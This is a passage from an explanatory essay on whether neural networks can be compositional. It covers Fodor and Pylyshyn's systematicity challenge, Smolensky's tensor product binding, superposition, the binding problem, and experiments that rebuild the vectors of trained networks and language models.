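# Compositionality in neural networks and the case that its absence blocks general intelligence

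## The argument and its terms

Something is compositional if its parts and the way they are combined determine what it is or means. English sentences are largely compositional. Anyone who knows the words "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and how English orders subject and object, can understand "dogs chase cats" on first hearing. Philosophers and psychologists have long used compositionality to explain how a person with a finite memory can understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Since the 1980s they have also argued about whether artificial neural networks can be compositional. These networks now underlie most work in artificial intelligence, and some critics hold that a lack of compositionality will keep them from general intelligence, meaning competence across the range of tasks that people can learn.

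The critics' case is scattered over several fields, and few of them state it whole. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. General intelligence requires recombining known parts. No learner meets every situation in advance, so it has to deal with new ones by putting together things it already knows.
2. Neural networks store what they learn in distributed representations, which are patterns spread over many units, and these patterns contain no explicit parts that the network could use again elsewhere.
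3. So networks cannot reliably handle new combinations of familiar parts.
4. So they fail to transfer what they have learned to other tasks, and they fail to act on their own where nobody controls the conditions.

Each step that begins with "so" depends on an unstated assumption. The step to unreliable recombination requires that only explicit parts could make recombination reliable. The step to failed transfer requires that the bottleneck is recombination rather than, for example, memory or a shortage of data.

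Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues (2019), at the company GoodAI, made an early version of the argument about AI in *ToyArchitecture*, which proposed a design for agents in realistic environments, with noisy sensors and only a partial view of what is going on. They wrote that the deep networks of the time could not build a model of the world out of suitable conceptual or local representations without supervision, and that this limited the reuse of knowledge in other tasks. They listed this as one of several problems, along with inefficient use of data and learning algorithms that need each training example to be independent of the last.

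### Networks, vectors and two kinds of code

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors, without anyone writing in the rules. At any moment, the outputs of a group of units form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector and transforms it layer by layer.

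In a local representation, each unit stands for one item, so unit 7 might be active only for "cat". In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Ten binary units can represent ten items with a local code and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with a distributed one. Similar items can also have similar patterns, so some of what the network learns about cats carries over to dogs. But no single unit means "cat", so a person who inspects the units one at a time may learn very little.

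### Counting the combinations

Suppose every object in a small world has a colour, shape, size, material and position, and each property can take ten values. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible objects but only 5 × 10 = 50 values. A learner that treats every object as a separate fact has 100,000 facts to learn, while one that learns the values and a rule for combining them has only 50 values and the rule to learn. A sixth property raises the number of objects to 1,000,000 but the number of values only to 60. In general, *k* properties with *n* values each give *n*ᵏ combinations and *nk* values. The first premise looks so strong because the number of combinations soon exceeds what a learner can memorise.

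In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) predict that a learner that composes will need training data in proportion to the number of concepts. If the concepts combine freely, they expect a learner that does not compose to need exponentially more.

That proviso matters because the learner needs fewer examples only where the properties vary independently. Idioms don't meet this condition, so the meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" don't help a learner understand "the man kicked the bucket". The number of values also doesn't determine how many examples are needed, because the examples must let the learner tell the properties apart. Ten objects, each with a new value of every property, would display all fifty values, but if the only red object is also the only round one, the learner cannot tell which feature is the colour and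 which the shape.

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences, as described in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024). One speaker knows what each name and predicate means, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching both a new name, "z", in a single sentence, "Fz", and seeing who then understands "Gz" and "Hz". Tests of compositional generalisation still follow this plan, checking whether a learner behaves correctly on new combinations of parts it learned in training.

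### The 1988 dilemma

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, is the classic attack on neural networks. Their subject was the human mind. They criticized connectionism, the school that modelled the mind as a neural network, and defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer.

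Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", so one rule covers every case, however complicated P and Q are. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, although its label does, and swapping all the labels would not change how the network runs.

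Fodor and Pylyshyn held that spreading each node over a thousand units would not give it constituents. A representation has constituents only when its parts are also representations, and a pattern can cover many units without any part of it meaning anything. Their complaint applies to local codes as much as to distributed ones, although critics often state the second premise as if distribution were the problem.

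One reason to think that minds have constituents is productivity, the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences by finite means. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this capacity, citing "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which almost nobody can follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory, since people easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". But they did not want their case to depend on idealising human capacity as infinite, so they turned to a more modest argument.

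Systematicity is the link between abilities by which a mind that can grasp "John loves the girl" can also grasp "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book, one entry at a time, could easily know the first sentence and not the second, but no native speaker is like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were systematic too, so that a creature that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn the reverse. They offered no experiment to support this and said only that they were "prepared to bet" on it. Systematicity depends on compositionality because knowing one sentence helps with the other only if each word means roughly the same thing in both.

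A network can easily lack this link. If it has one unit for John as the one who loves and another for John as the one loved, nothing connects the two, so training on either does not change the other.

The argument therefore poses a dilemma. A network cannot explain systematicity if it has no constituent structure. If it does have such structure, and operations that respond to it, then it merely implements a symbol system, and the explanation lies in that system. Russin and colleagues add that this two-part form is a common reading, and that the argument could also be read as a single objection.

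The charge that a network merely implements a symbol system is unwelcome to psychologists who hoped networks would replace symbols, but it is close to good news for engineers, because such a network can recombine parts as well as the symbol system does. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbol systems. Their paper therefore supports the claim that being a network does not by itself make a system compositional, which is weaker than the claim critics of AI usually want. According to Russin and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument appeals to features a network keeps even when it implements a symbol system, so that, taken literally, it would prove that those networks lack systematicity too. Robert Hadley objected that Classical architecture does not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a Classical machine with gaps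 in it.

Connectionists gave three answers. Eliminativists accepted that networks contain no symbol structures and concluded that minds contain none either. Rumelhart and McClelland leaned toward this view when they denied that recursion is essential to human thought. It is the most radical of the three answers, and it has the most trouble explaining why people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John".

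Implementationalists accepted the criticism and treated networks as a way to implement symbolic systems. David Touretzky's BoltzCONS, for instance, used a network to build the stacks and list operations of the programming language Lisp. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to this approach in principle, though they expected connectionism to lose many of its fans by adopting it.

The third answer, from Paul Smolensky, had the most influence on later work on networks. He held that a network's vectors can encode structures such as sentence trees, by a method called the tensor product, and that symbolic rules approximately describe what the network does. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes the aim as a system that has combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to that syntax, but is not Classical. Smolensky pointed out that the pattern for "coffee" obtained by comparing "can with coffee"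 and "can without coffee" would differ from the one obtained from "man with coffee" and "man without coffee". "Coffee" is therefore represented by a family of similar patterns that vary with context. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this gave up compositionality, and Fodor was still rejecting the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). Whether parts that stay only roughly the same can be recombined reliably looks like a question for measurement, but the networks needed to measure it didn't exist in 1988.

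The debate was never clearly settled. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford objected that structure could not be the main point of disagreement, because connectionists had made numerous attempts to represent it. There were many more such models by 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

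### Four claims that come apart

Current versions of the argument often slide from the claim that nobody can read a network's representations to the claim that the network is not compositional. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, for example, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) write that distributed representations make networks opaque and that this opacity makes it harder for the networks to manipulate components. The argument involves at least four claims, and each can be true while another is false.

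One is that humans cannot read the representation. In the world of 100,000 objects, we could encode each object with fifty units, one for each value, and anyone could read that code. If we then multiply every vector by a random invertible matrix, each unit becomes a mixture of all fifty values, and inspecting single units no longer shows which values an object has. No information is lost, because multiplying by the inverse matrix brings the original back. A layer of a network also multiplies by a matrix, so the next layer can recover any value it needs.

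The claim that neural networks lack compositionality can also mean that their representations have no structure. *Predicate learning in neural systems* (Martin and Doumas, 2018) says that a structured system needs elements that carry information about the world, a way of recording how those elements are arranged, and a way of deriving new structures from old ones. It must also be able to change the arrangement without altering the elements. Martin and Doumas suspected that the deep networks of the time generalised poorly because they lacked such representations, and they presented another neural network that learned them from unstructured data.

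A further claim is that networks do not reuse the parts. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and others on a transformer, the design behind most language models. The tasks were built by recombining a few hidden variables. The researchers could decode those variables from the network's activity, but the network did not use them on unfamiliar kinds of task, and it failed at those. It handled these tasks only after the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

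The last claim is that behaviour fails on new combinations. A table with 100,000 entries would pass every test in the five-property world without containing any structure. Psychologists found a milder form of this problem when they tested whether animals grasp "same" and "different" by showing them a pair of items and asking for a matching pair. Some animals could succeed by responding to how varied the items in a display were. Failure can also mislead, because a young child may understand that hidden objects still exist but not show it when tested.

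The word "explicit" in the second premise can cause the same confusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the structure of the data a program works on to be explicit, but not the program's rules. A Classical machine can have its whole program wired in, with no written rules. So the fact that nobody can find a grammar written inside a language model is not evidence against compositionality.

Vegner and colleagues sort much of this out with two terms. Behavioural systematicity is a matter of what a system does on new combinations; representational systematicity is a matter of what its internal states are like. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, and most benchmarks since have measured behaviour. What a result reveals about the inside depends on the test:

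- If the test allows shortcuts, neither success nor failure reveals much. SCAN, a widely used test in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions, is one of their examples, because other researchers got good scores on it with simple modelling tricks.
- If the test is sound and the network passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would predict structured representations inside. Somebody still has to look. Finding none would overturn their view.
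- If the test is sound and the network fails, it may lack structured representations, or it may have them and be unable to bring them to bear on its output.

What counts as sound depends on how new the combinations are. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is weakly systematic if it handles new sentences whose words all appeared in the same grammatical positions during training. For example, its training data might include "Mary" as a subject and "John" as an object, but never "Mary loves John". Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires handling a word in a position it never occupied in training, such as "Mary" as an object when it had appeared only as a subject. Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks test only the lower two levels. Outsiders usually cannot determine the level for a large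 commercial model, because they do not know what text it was trained on.

### Who holds the argument, and what would count against it

Woydt and colleagues argue that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities. Their own experiments re-examine one small network trained by meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the network learns how to learn. That is narrow support for so broad a claim, although they also cite failures that others found in larger models. Their conclusion is also milder than their paper's title suggests, because they don't claim that networks can never learn these abilities. They consider reinforcement learning for language models that reason an important breakthrough, expect hybrids of networks and symbols to do well, and leave open whether scale alone might bring the missing abilities.

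Russin and colleagues disagree, arguing that contemporary networks have plausibly overcome the objection that they cannot reproduce compositional behaviour, though many individual networks still fall short. Vegner and colleagues judge the evidence on representations to be mixed, because researchers can sometimes extract structure from networks but the networks often take shortcuts anyway. In work that Vegner and colleagues survey, Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that language models can already encode symbols. Klaus Greff and others argued in 2020 that networks generalise poorly because they cannot solve binding, the problem of recording which element goes with which position or property.

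These people are not all disputing the same premise, so it helps to ask what evidence would hurt each one.

The claim that general intelligence requires recombination is the hardest premise to test. It would count against the claim if a system handled a wide range of new tasks purely by comparing them to remembered ones, or if human thought proved much less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Woydt and colleagues concede that visual patterns and sequences of movement may not break into discrete symbols as sentences do. Because a defender can redescribe almost any success as recombination after the fact, the claim can be tested only if someone names the parts beforehand.

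A mathematical construction is enough to refute the claim that distributed representations can never contain reusable parts. Refuting the claim that trained networks lack such parts requires finding the pattern for a part in a trained network, showing that it recurs across contexts, and showing that changing it changes the output as predicted. Reading the part out with a decoder is not enough. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which researchers decoded properties that were irrelevant to the network's task.

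Success at Hadley's strong level, in networks whose training data the experimenters know, would refute the claim that networks cannot recombine reliably. Woydt and colleagues observe that a single compositional network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who allowed for hand-built ones, but a training method that dependably produced such networks would. They also distinguish errors that follow a rule from errors that don't. A network that always reads "red before blue twice" as "(red before blue) twice" has a rule, though it may be the wrong one, while a network whose reading changes with the colours has none. Networks might also recombine correctly without structured representations. That would leave the second premise intact but remove its consequences, and Vegner and colleagues say it would be a significant theoretical breakthrough.

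The most informative systems for judging claims about transfer and autonomy are those that do well on controlled tests of recombination but poorly at transfer or autonomy, or the reverse. If a system did badly on the tests but still applied its skills in unfamiliar settings, that would show that the tests measure something of minor practical importance. A system that passed them but failed when left alone, because it lost track of its goal or never gathered the information it needed, would show that the obstacle to autonomy is something other than recombination.

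## How a vector can hold a structure

Whether a distributed representation can contain reusable parts is a mathematical question, and it is easiest to start with an encoding that fails. Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), they add up to (4, 3) in either order. Adding the vector for "chase" changes both sums by the same amount, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, and no later layer can distinguish them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that order also matters in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and in logic, where "If P, then Q" differs from "If Q, then P".

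The sum records which words are present but not who is chasing whom. The problem of how to record such relations is called the binding problem. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to how the brain combines an object's colour, shape and movement when different cells respond to each.

The same problem arises with pictures. Suppose a network has some units for colours and others for shapes. A picture of a red apple and a green pear activates the units for red, green, apple and pear, but so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear. The code works well only when there is one object at a time. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) use this example in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* to explain the superposition catastrophe, a simple form of which Rosenblatt described in 1961.

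A separate unit for each combination, such as "red apple", would remove the ambiguity. But the network would again have to learn 100,000 separate facts in the five-property world, and, as with the separate units for John as lover and John as loved, it could not reuse anything from one combination in another. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way, since they would have to learn a separate vector for every word in every position.

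### More features than dimensions

The term "distributed" can describe two different kinds of code, which *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates with coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects. One kind of code has a unit for each colour and each shape, so it needs eight units, and each object activates two of them. A green square gets a sensible code even if none appeared in training. The other kind gives each object its own pattern of ones and zeros, which takes only four units. The patterns for green objects need not have anything in common, so a later unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs generally cannot pick out all the green ones.

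Olah calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition. In current usage, superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property such as "green". (The superposition catastrophe takes its name from an older sense of the word, the adding together of patterns.)

A network cannot both pack in a huge number of features (superposition) and let them combine freely (composition), because both use the same limited set of states. A group of *m* on/off units has 2ᵐ possible states. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so the group can represent at most *m* of them. If only one feature occurs at a time, each state can stand for a different feature, so the group can represent 2ᵐ.

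It can compromise when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with very small networks that had to squeeze *n* features through fewer than *n* dimensions and then reconstruct them. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives the main version as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x lists the features, the columns of W are the vectors that encode them, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. It did the same without the ReLU, however sparse the features were. With sparse features and the ReLU, it packed in more features than it had dimensions, at angles other than 90 degrees.

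An example with three features in a plane shows why sparsity matters. Their vectors are 120 degrees apart, each with length 1, and b is zero. If one feature is on, the network computes 1 for it and −½ for each of the others. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the output is exactly right. If two are on, the output for each is ½ instead of 1. If all three are on, the vectors cancel and every output is 0.

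Superposition explains how a vector can hold many features, but it does not explain binding, which is how the vector records which features belong to the same object. A network could represent a thousand colours and shapes in a hundred dimensions and still be unable to tell a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a general solution, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It starts by describing a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Roles get vectors too. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector, which gives a table of products, or matrix. This operation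 is the tensor product, written ⊗. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The vector for "cats" is still (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is still (3, 1). The subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Only two role vectors can be independent in two dimensions, so we leave out the verb, which has the same role in both sentences. The table below lists the two rows of each matrix.

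| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject noun ⊗ subject role | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object noun ⊗ object role | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Sum | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |
| Sum multiplied by (1, −1) | (1, 2), which is "cats" | (3, 1), which is "dogs" |

The two sums differ, and the last line recovers the subject of each sentence. Smolensky calls this step unbinding. It needs a vector u whose product with the subject role is 1 and whose product with the object role is 0. Here that vector is (1, −1), because 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Multiplying the sum by u keeps the subject and cancels the object:

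(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)u = Σᵢ fᵢ(rᵢ · u) = f_subject

The vector (0, 1) recovers the object in the same way. These steps use only multiplication and addition, which the layers of a network already do.

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The filler vectors can be anything. The proof assumes each role has only one filler.

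A simpler method multiplies by the role vector itself instead of working out u. This gives the right filler, apart from a change of scale, if the role vectors are at right angles to each other. Otherwise the other fillers are mixed in, with the filler of role *j* weighted by (rⱼ · rᵢ)/(rᵢ · rᵢ) relative to the filler of role *i*. In our example this weight is 1, so the object is mixed in at full strength. Multiplying the first sentence by (1, 0) gives (4, 3), the same ambiguous sum we started with.

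Exact unbinding of *N* roles needs role vectors with at least *N* entries. If a network has more roles than entries, it loses accuracy gradually. Smolensky analyzed the lazy method for random role vectors of length 1 with *N* entries. The expected size of the leak from one role into another is √(2/(π(*N* − 1))), so the leaks together become as large as the correct filler at about √(π(*N* − 1)/2) + 1 bindings, or about 13 bindings for 100 entries and 40 for 1,000. He considered this a very conservative estimate because it adds up the sizes of the errors, many of which would have opposite signs and cancel. For comparison, Greff and colleagues cite estimates that human working memory holds between three and nine objects.

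The designer of such a code still has to choose suitable roles. Suppose a network adds the representation of the letter pair "ab" to that of "cd", using "first" and "second" as roles. The sum is the same as for "ad" plus "cb", so it does not record which letters were paired, and the binding problem recurs. Smolensky instead used roles that depend on context, such as "followed by b", which keep the pairs distinct. But a network that describes each letter only by its immediate neighbours cannot tell a string of three a's from a string of four.

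Many earlier networks are special cases of the tensor product. If the subject role were (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), the columns of the matrix would be the two noun vectors side by side. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, was arranged this way, with a separate group of input units for each of seven letters. Such a network has no units for an eighth letter. If the roles are themselves distributed, every unit can help represent every word, and the bindings still don't get mixed up.

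### The cost of nesting

If fillers have *n* entries and roles have *m*, the representation has *nm*. With 1,000 entries for words and 20 for roles, that is a manageable 20,000. But sentences can contain other sentences. In "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", the rat is the object of a clause inside a clause, so its role is itself a structure. Smolensky represented such roles by multiplying again, as in f ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₂. Each level of nesting then multiplies the size by 20, to 400,000 and then 8,000,000.

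Smolensky also described a way to encode trees by giving each position its own role vector, named by the path to it, such as "left, then right, then right". The number of positions doubles with every level, so a full tree ten levels deep has 1,024 at the bottom, and exact unbinding needs as many independent role vectors. But he also proved that extracting the left or right branch is a linear operation on the tree's vector, as is joining two trees into a larger one. A network could therefore extract a whole subtree by multiplying the vector by one fixed matrix, without taking the tree apart word by word.

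Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate described in the 1990s, avoid the growth. Greff and colleagues list Plate's work among several modifications of Smolensky's scheme. Fillers and roles have the same number of entries, *n*. Instead of keeping all *n*² products, the network adds them up along the diagonals of the matrix, wrapping round at the edges, and keeps only the *n* totals. The formula is

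cₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ rₖ₋ⱼ,

where subscripts start again from zero when they run past the end. The result is as long as the vector for a single word, so it can serve as a filler in a larger structure, and that one in a larger structure still. With 1,000 entries, a tensor product of two vectors has a million and a product of three has a billion, while the holographic version stays at 1,000.

This method loses information. In two dimensions, let "cats" and the subject role both be (1, 0), and "dogs" and the object role both be (0, 1). Then "cats" as subject gives (1, 0), and so does "dogs" as object. As a result, "cats chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" both come out as (1, 1). Long random vectors make complete collisions like this very unlikely, but unbinding still returns the right filler mixed with noise. The noise grows with the number of pairs in the vector and shrinks as the vectors get longer.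 The usual remedy is to compare the noisy result with a list of known fillers and take the closest, which works as long as the noise is small enough and the right filler is on the list.

### Structure that nobody can read

A tensor product representation can be perfectly regular and look like a meaningless list of numbers. McCoy and colleagues make this point with a more general form,

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

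in which W is a matrix that mixes the entries and b is a constant vector. They illustrate it with pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the simplest code for "CA" is (3, 1), and anyone can read it.

Let W have the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), and let b be (0.5, −7). The pair "CA" becomes (5.5, −1), "CB" becomes (4.5, 2), "AA" becomes (1.5, −3) and "AB" becomes (0.5, 0). Changing the first letter from A to C always adds (4, 2), whatever the second letter is, so the parts are as separate as before, even though someone looking at (4.5, 2) would have no reason to suspect a C. As with the coloured objects earlier, the next layer can undo the mixing, provided that W never sends two different structures to the same vector. Unlike in that example, the vector preserves the arrangement of the parts as well as their identity.

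A code can also be hard to read because some of its vectors have no meaning of their own. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which encode information by reference. For example, a network might add the same arbitrary vector to "red" and to "apple" to link them. A researcher searching the network for meaningful directions would find "red" and "apple" but could easily overlook the vector that links them.

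### Fodor and McLaughlin's reply

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991; first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin denied that Smolensky had met the challenge. Their main objection was that a tensor product does not actually contain its constituents. Nobody can write the sentence "Jack loves Jill" without writing the word "Jack". But in our example the matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and the vector for "cats", (1, 2), does not appear in it. They argued that an absent constituent cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why someone who can think one thought can also think a related one.

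They raised two further objections, which Guarini (1996) sets out and answers in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*. One was that a vector can be taken apart in more than one way. Any vector is the sum of countless pairs of other vectors, so nothing about (4, 3) and (3, 1) makes "cats" and "dogs" the true components. Guarini replies that the same is true of sentences. We could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a Classical machine cuts it at the spaces only because its builders made it respond to them. Likewise, a tensor product network's particular fillers and roles determine how it takes a vector apart.

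Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that connectionism allows systematicity but doesn't guarantee it, as they thought the Classical picture does. They accepted that Smolensky could wire up a network that represents "a loves b" if and only if it can represent "b loves a". But he could just as well wire one up so that the ability to represent "a loves b" came with the ability to represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answered that "connectionist architecture" is too vague a target. A network that forms all its representations by multiplying fillers and roles and adding the products can represent either both "a loves b" and "b loves a" or neither, depending on whether it has the vectors for a, b and "loves".

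Smolensky's own defence concerned processing. He wanted networks to handle a parse tree by satisfying many soft constraints at once instead of applying symbolic rules one after another. Guarini explains that when a neural network implements a Classical program, the program's rules describe everything the system does, except for hardware faults. In Smolensky's networks, only a description at the level of the units is complete and exact. Smolensky hoped this difference would answer the charge that his networks merely implemented a Classical system.

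The exchange went on for years. Smolensky published a sixty-seven-page reply, and McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, answered only part of it. By then, according to Fodor, Smolensky was claiming that the vectors encode Classical trees, which moved him closer to the implementation he had wanted to avoid. Hadley noted that if the original objection was right, other existing connectionist systems would probably fail too. In 2009, *Systematicity redux* was still defending the challenge against people who denied that thought is systematic.

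The objection that absent parts cannot be causes matters little for the argument about AI. If we change the subject of our sentence from "cats" to "dogs", the matrix changes by exactly (2, 0), (−1, 0), whatever the object is. A layer that unbinds the subject then gives a different output. An engineer can therefore say that the part affects the behaviour, whether or not it meets Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a constituent. The objection about guarantees does apply to AI, because the mathematics proves only that a network can have a code like this, and a network that learns from examples may end up with a different one.

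### Binding as the cause of weak generalisation

Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that most neural networks of the time could not bind information flexibly, and that this was the underlying cause of their weak generalisation, including their need for large amounts of data and their trouble with new tasks. They attributed the problem to the way information flows through an ordinary network. The design and the weights largely fix the routes during training, so the network cannot easily regroup its features when given an unfamiliar set of objects.

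Greff and colleagues divide the problem into three tasks. A network has to separate raw input into objects, keep each object's features together and apart from those of other objects, and relate the objects to one another. The tensor product addresses the second task, which is hard for a plain network. If all objects share the same feature units, the features of an apple and a pear get mixed up. If each object has its own units, the features stay separate, but the network has no common format for comparing the objects, and what it learns about red in one set of units doesn't apply in another. Greff and colleagues therefore want representations that are separate but have the same format. Tensor products provide that, and so do designs that give each object its own slot.

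They cited several failures as evidence. Image classifiers relied on texture more than shape. Programs trained to play the video game Breakout failed when someone moved the paddle slightly or added a wall. Networks also had trouble learning to tell whether two shapes were the same.

The last of these fits the diagnosis best, because comparing two shapes requires representing them separately. The others have rival explanations. A classifier may rely on texture because texture was enough to predict the training labels, and a program trained with the paddle in only one position had no examples showing that the position can vary. The paper is a survey, and none of these findings comes from an experiment that improved binding while holding everything else constant. It therefore makes a reasonable case that binding matters but does not establish that binding is the root cause.

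The diagnosis also fits some designs better than others. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each piece of text, and its attention mechanism computes, for each input, how much information passes between them. Greff and colleagues themselves counted such models among those with slots. The ambiguity is a greater danger when a network has to represent several objects in one vector. Some vision-language models do this when they match pictures with captions, because they compute one vector for each picture and one for each caption.

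A good test for these models is to show them a red apple and a green pear and ask them to choose between "a red apple and a green pear" and "a green apple and a red pear". If a model's vectors are only sums of features, the two captions fit equally well and it will be right half the time. More objects make the test harder to pass by luck. With four objects of different shapes and colours, there are 24 ways to assign the colours, so a model that detects every colour and shape but binds none of them would pick the right description from the 24 about 4% of the time. The wrong captions have to use the same words as the right one, because a model can reject a caption that mentions an absent blue plum without binding anything.

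## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers test whether trained networks use codes like the tensor product by reading information out of the networks' vectors, rebuilding the vectors from a proposed structure, and editing them to see whether the networks' behaviour changes as predicted.

To read information out of a vector, a researcher usually trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the vector by a matrix and picks the answer with the highest score. If a probe can identify the subject of a sentence from the vector alone, the vector contains that information, though it may be a small part of what the vector holds and the network may never use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time,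 to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. All the networks did this perfectly, so their vectors must have held every number, yet linear probes on some of them did poorly at certain positions.

Rebuilding a vector demands more, because the proposed structure has to account for all of it. McCoy and colleagues do this with DISCOVER, a 2019 method that they extended to large language models in 2026. They then use the rebuilt parts to make edits.

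### Rebuilding a network's vectors

McCoy and colleagues' simplest example is a network that reverses lists of one to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies of the network on 50,000 lists, and none made a mistake on 5,000 new ones.

The vector must therefore record which letters appear and where. DISCOVER tests whether it does so with a tensor product:

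1. The researcher proposes fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be their positions counted from the left.
2. A second model receives the same lists. It can only produce a tensor product representation passed through a linear layer. Training adjusts its letter vectors, its role vectors and the linear layer to bring its output as close as possible to the encoder's vector, as measured by the mean squared difference.
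3. The researcher removes the encoder and feeds the second model's vectors to the original decoder, which has had no training on them.
4. The score is the share of test lists for which the decoder still writes the whole output correctly.

McCoy and colleagues compared five sets of roles. The best set counted positions from both ends, so that M in the list Q M Z C is "second from the left and third from the right". These bidirectional roles scored at least 99.98% in all ten runs. Counting only from the right did almost as well, but counting only from the left did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role also did poorly. That amounts to adding up the letters, the encoding that could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

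The failures matter because a method that could imitate any vector with any roles would reveal nothing. Bidirectional roles gave the second model more numbers to adjust, since there are 21 of them and only six positions from the left. That alone does not explain their better result, because another set, which described each letter by its two neighbours, had 729 roles and did worse.

Other networks gave similar results. McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network on each of three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. The networks were a multi-layer perceptron (which takes in the whole list at once), the recurrent network, an ordinary transformer, and a modified transformer whose decoder received only a single vector. They included the modified version because an ordinary transformer keeps a separate vector for each letter and may never have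 to pack several letters into one. With bidirectional roles, the mean score was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 0.973 for the modified transformer on reversal.

For networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task where the original order is irrelevant, the plain sum of letters fitted reasonably well. The networks seem to encode order mainly when their task requires it.

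### From letters to language models

Language models are transformers too, so they have no single vector that stands for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the full stop would summarise the sentence, because the model has not processed the whole sentence until then. They studied seven models with publicly available weights: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. Outsiders cannot run this kind of test on a commercial model whose weights are private.

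To check the guess, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each sentence from the full stop's vector. The decoder never failed on sentences like "The spy helped the poet". It typically reproduced more than 85% of noun lists and more than 50% of complicated sentences word for word. They then used DISCOVER to imitate the vectors. Its imitations worked perfectly for the simple sentences when it used the roles of subject, verb and object. For complicated sentences, positions counted from both ends fitted much better than grammatical roles, so the full stop's vector seems to store mainly word order.

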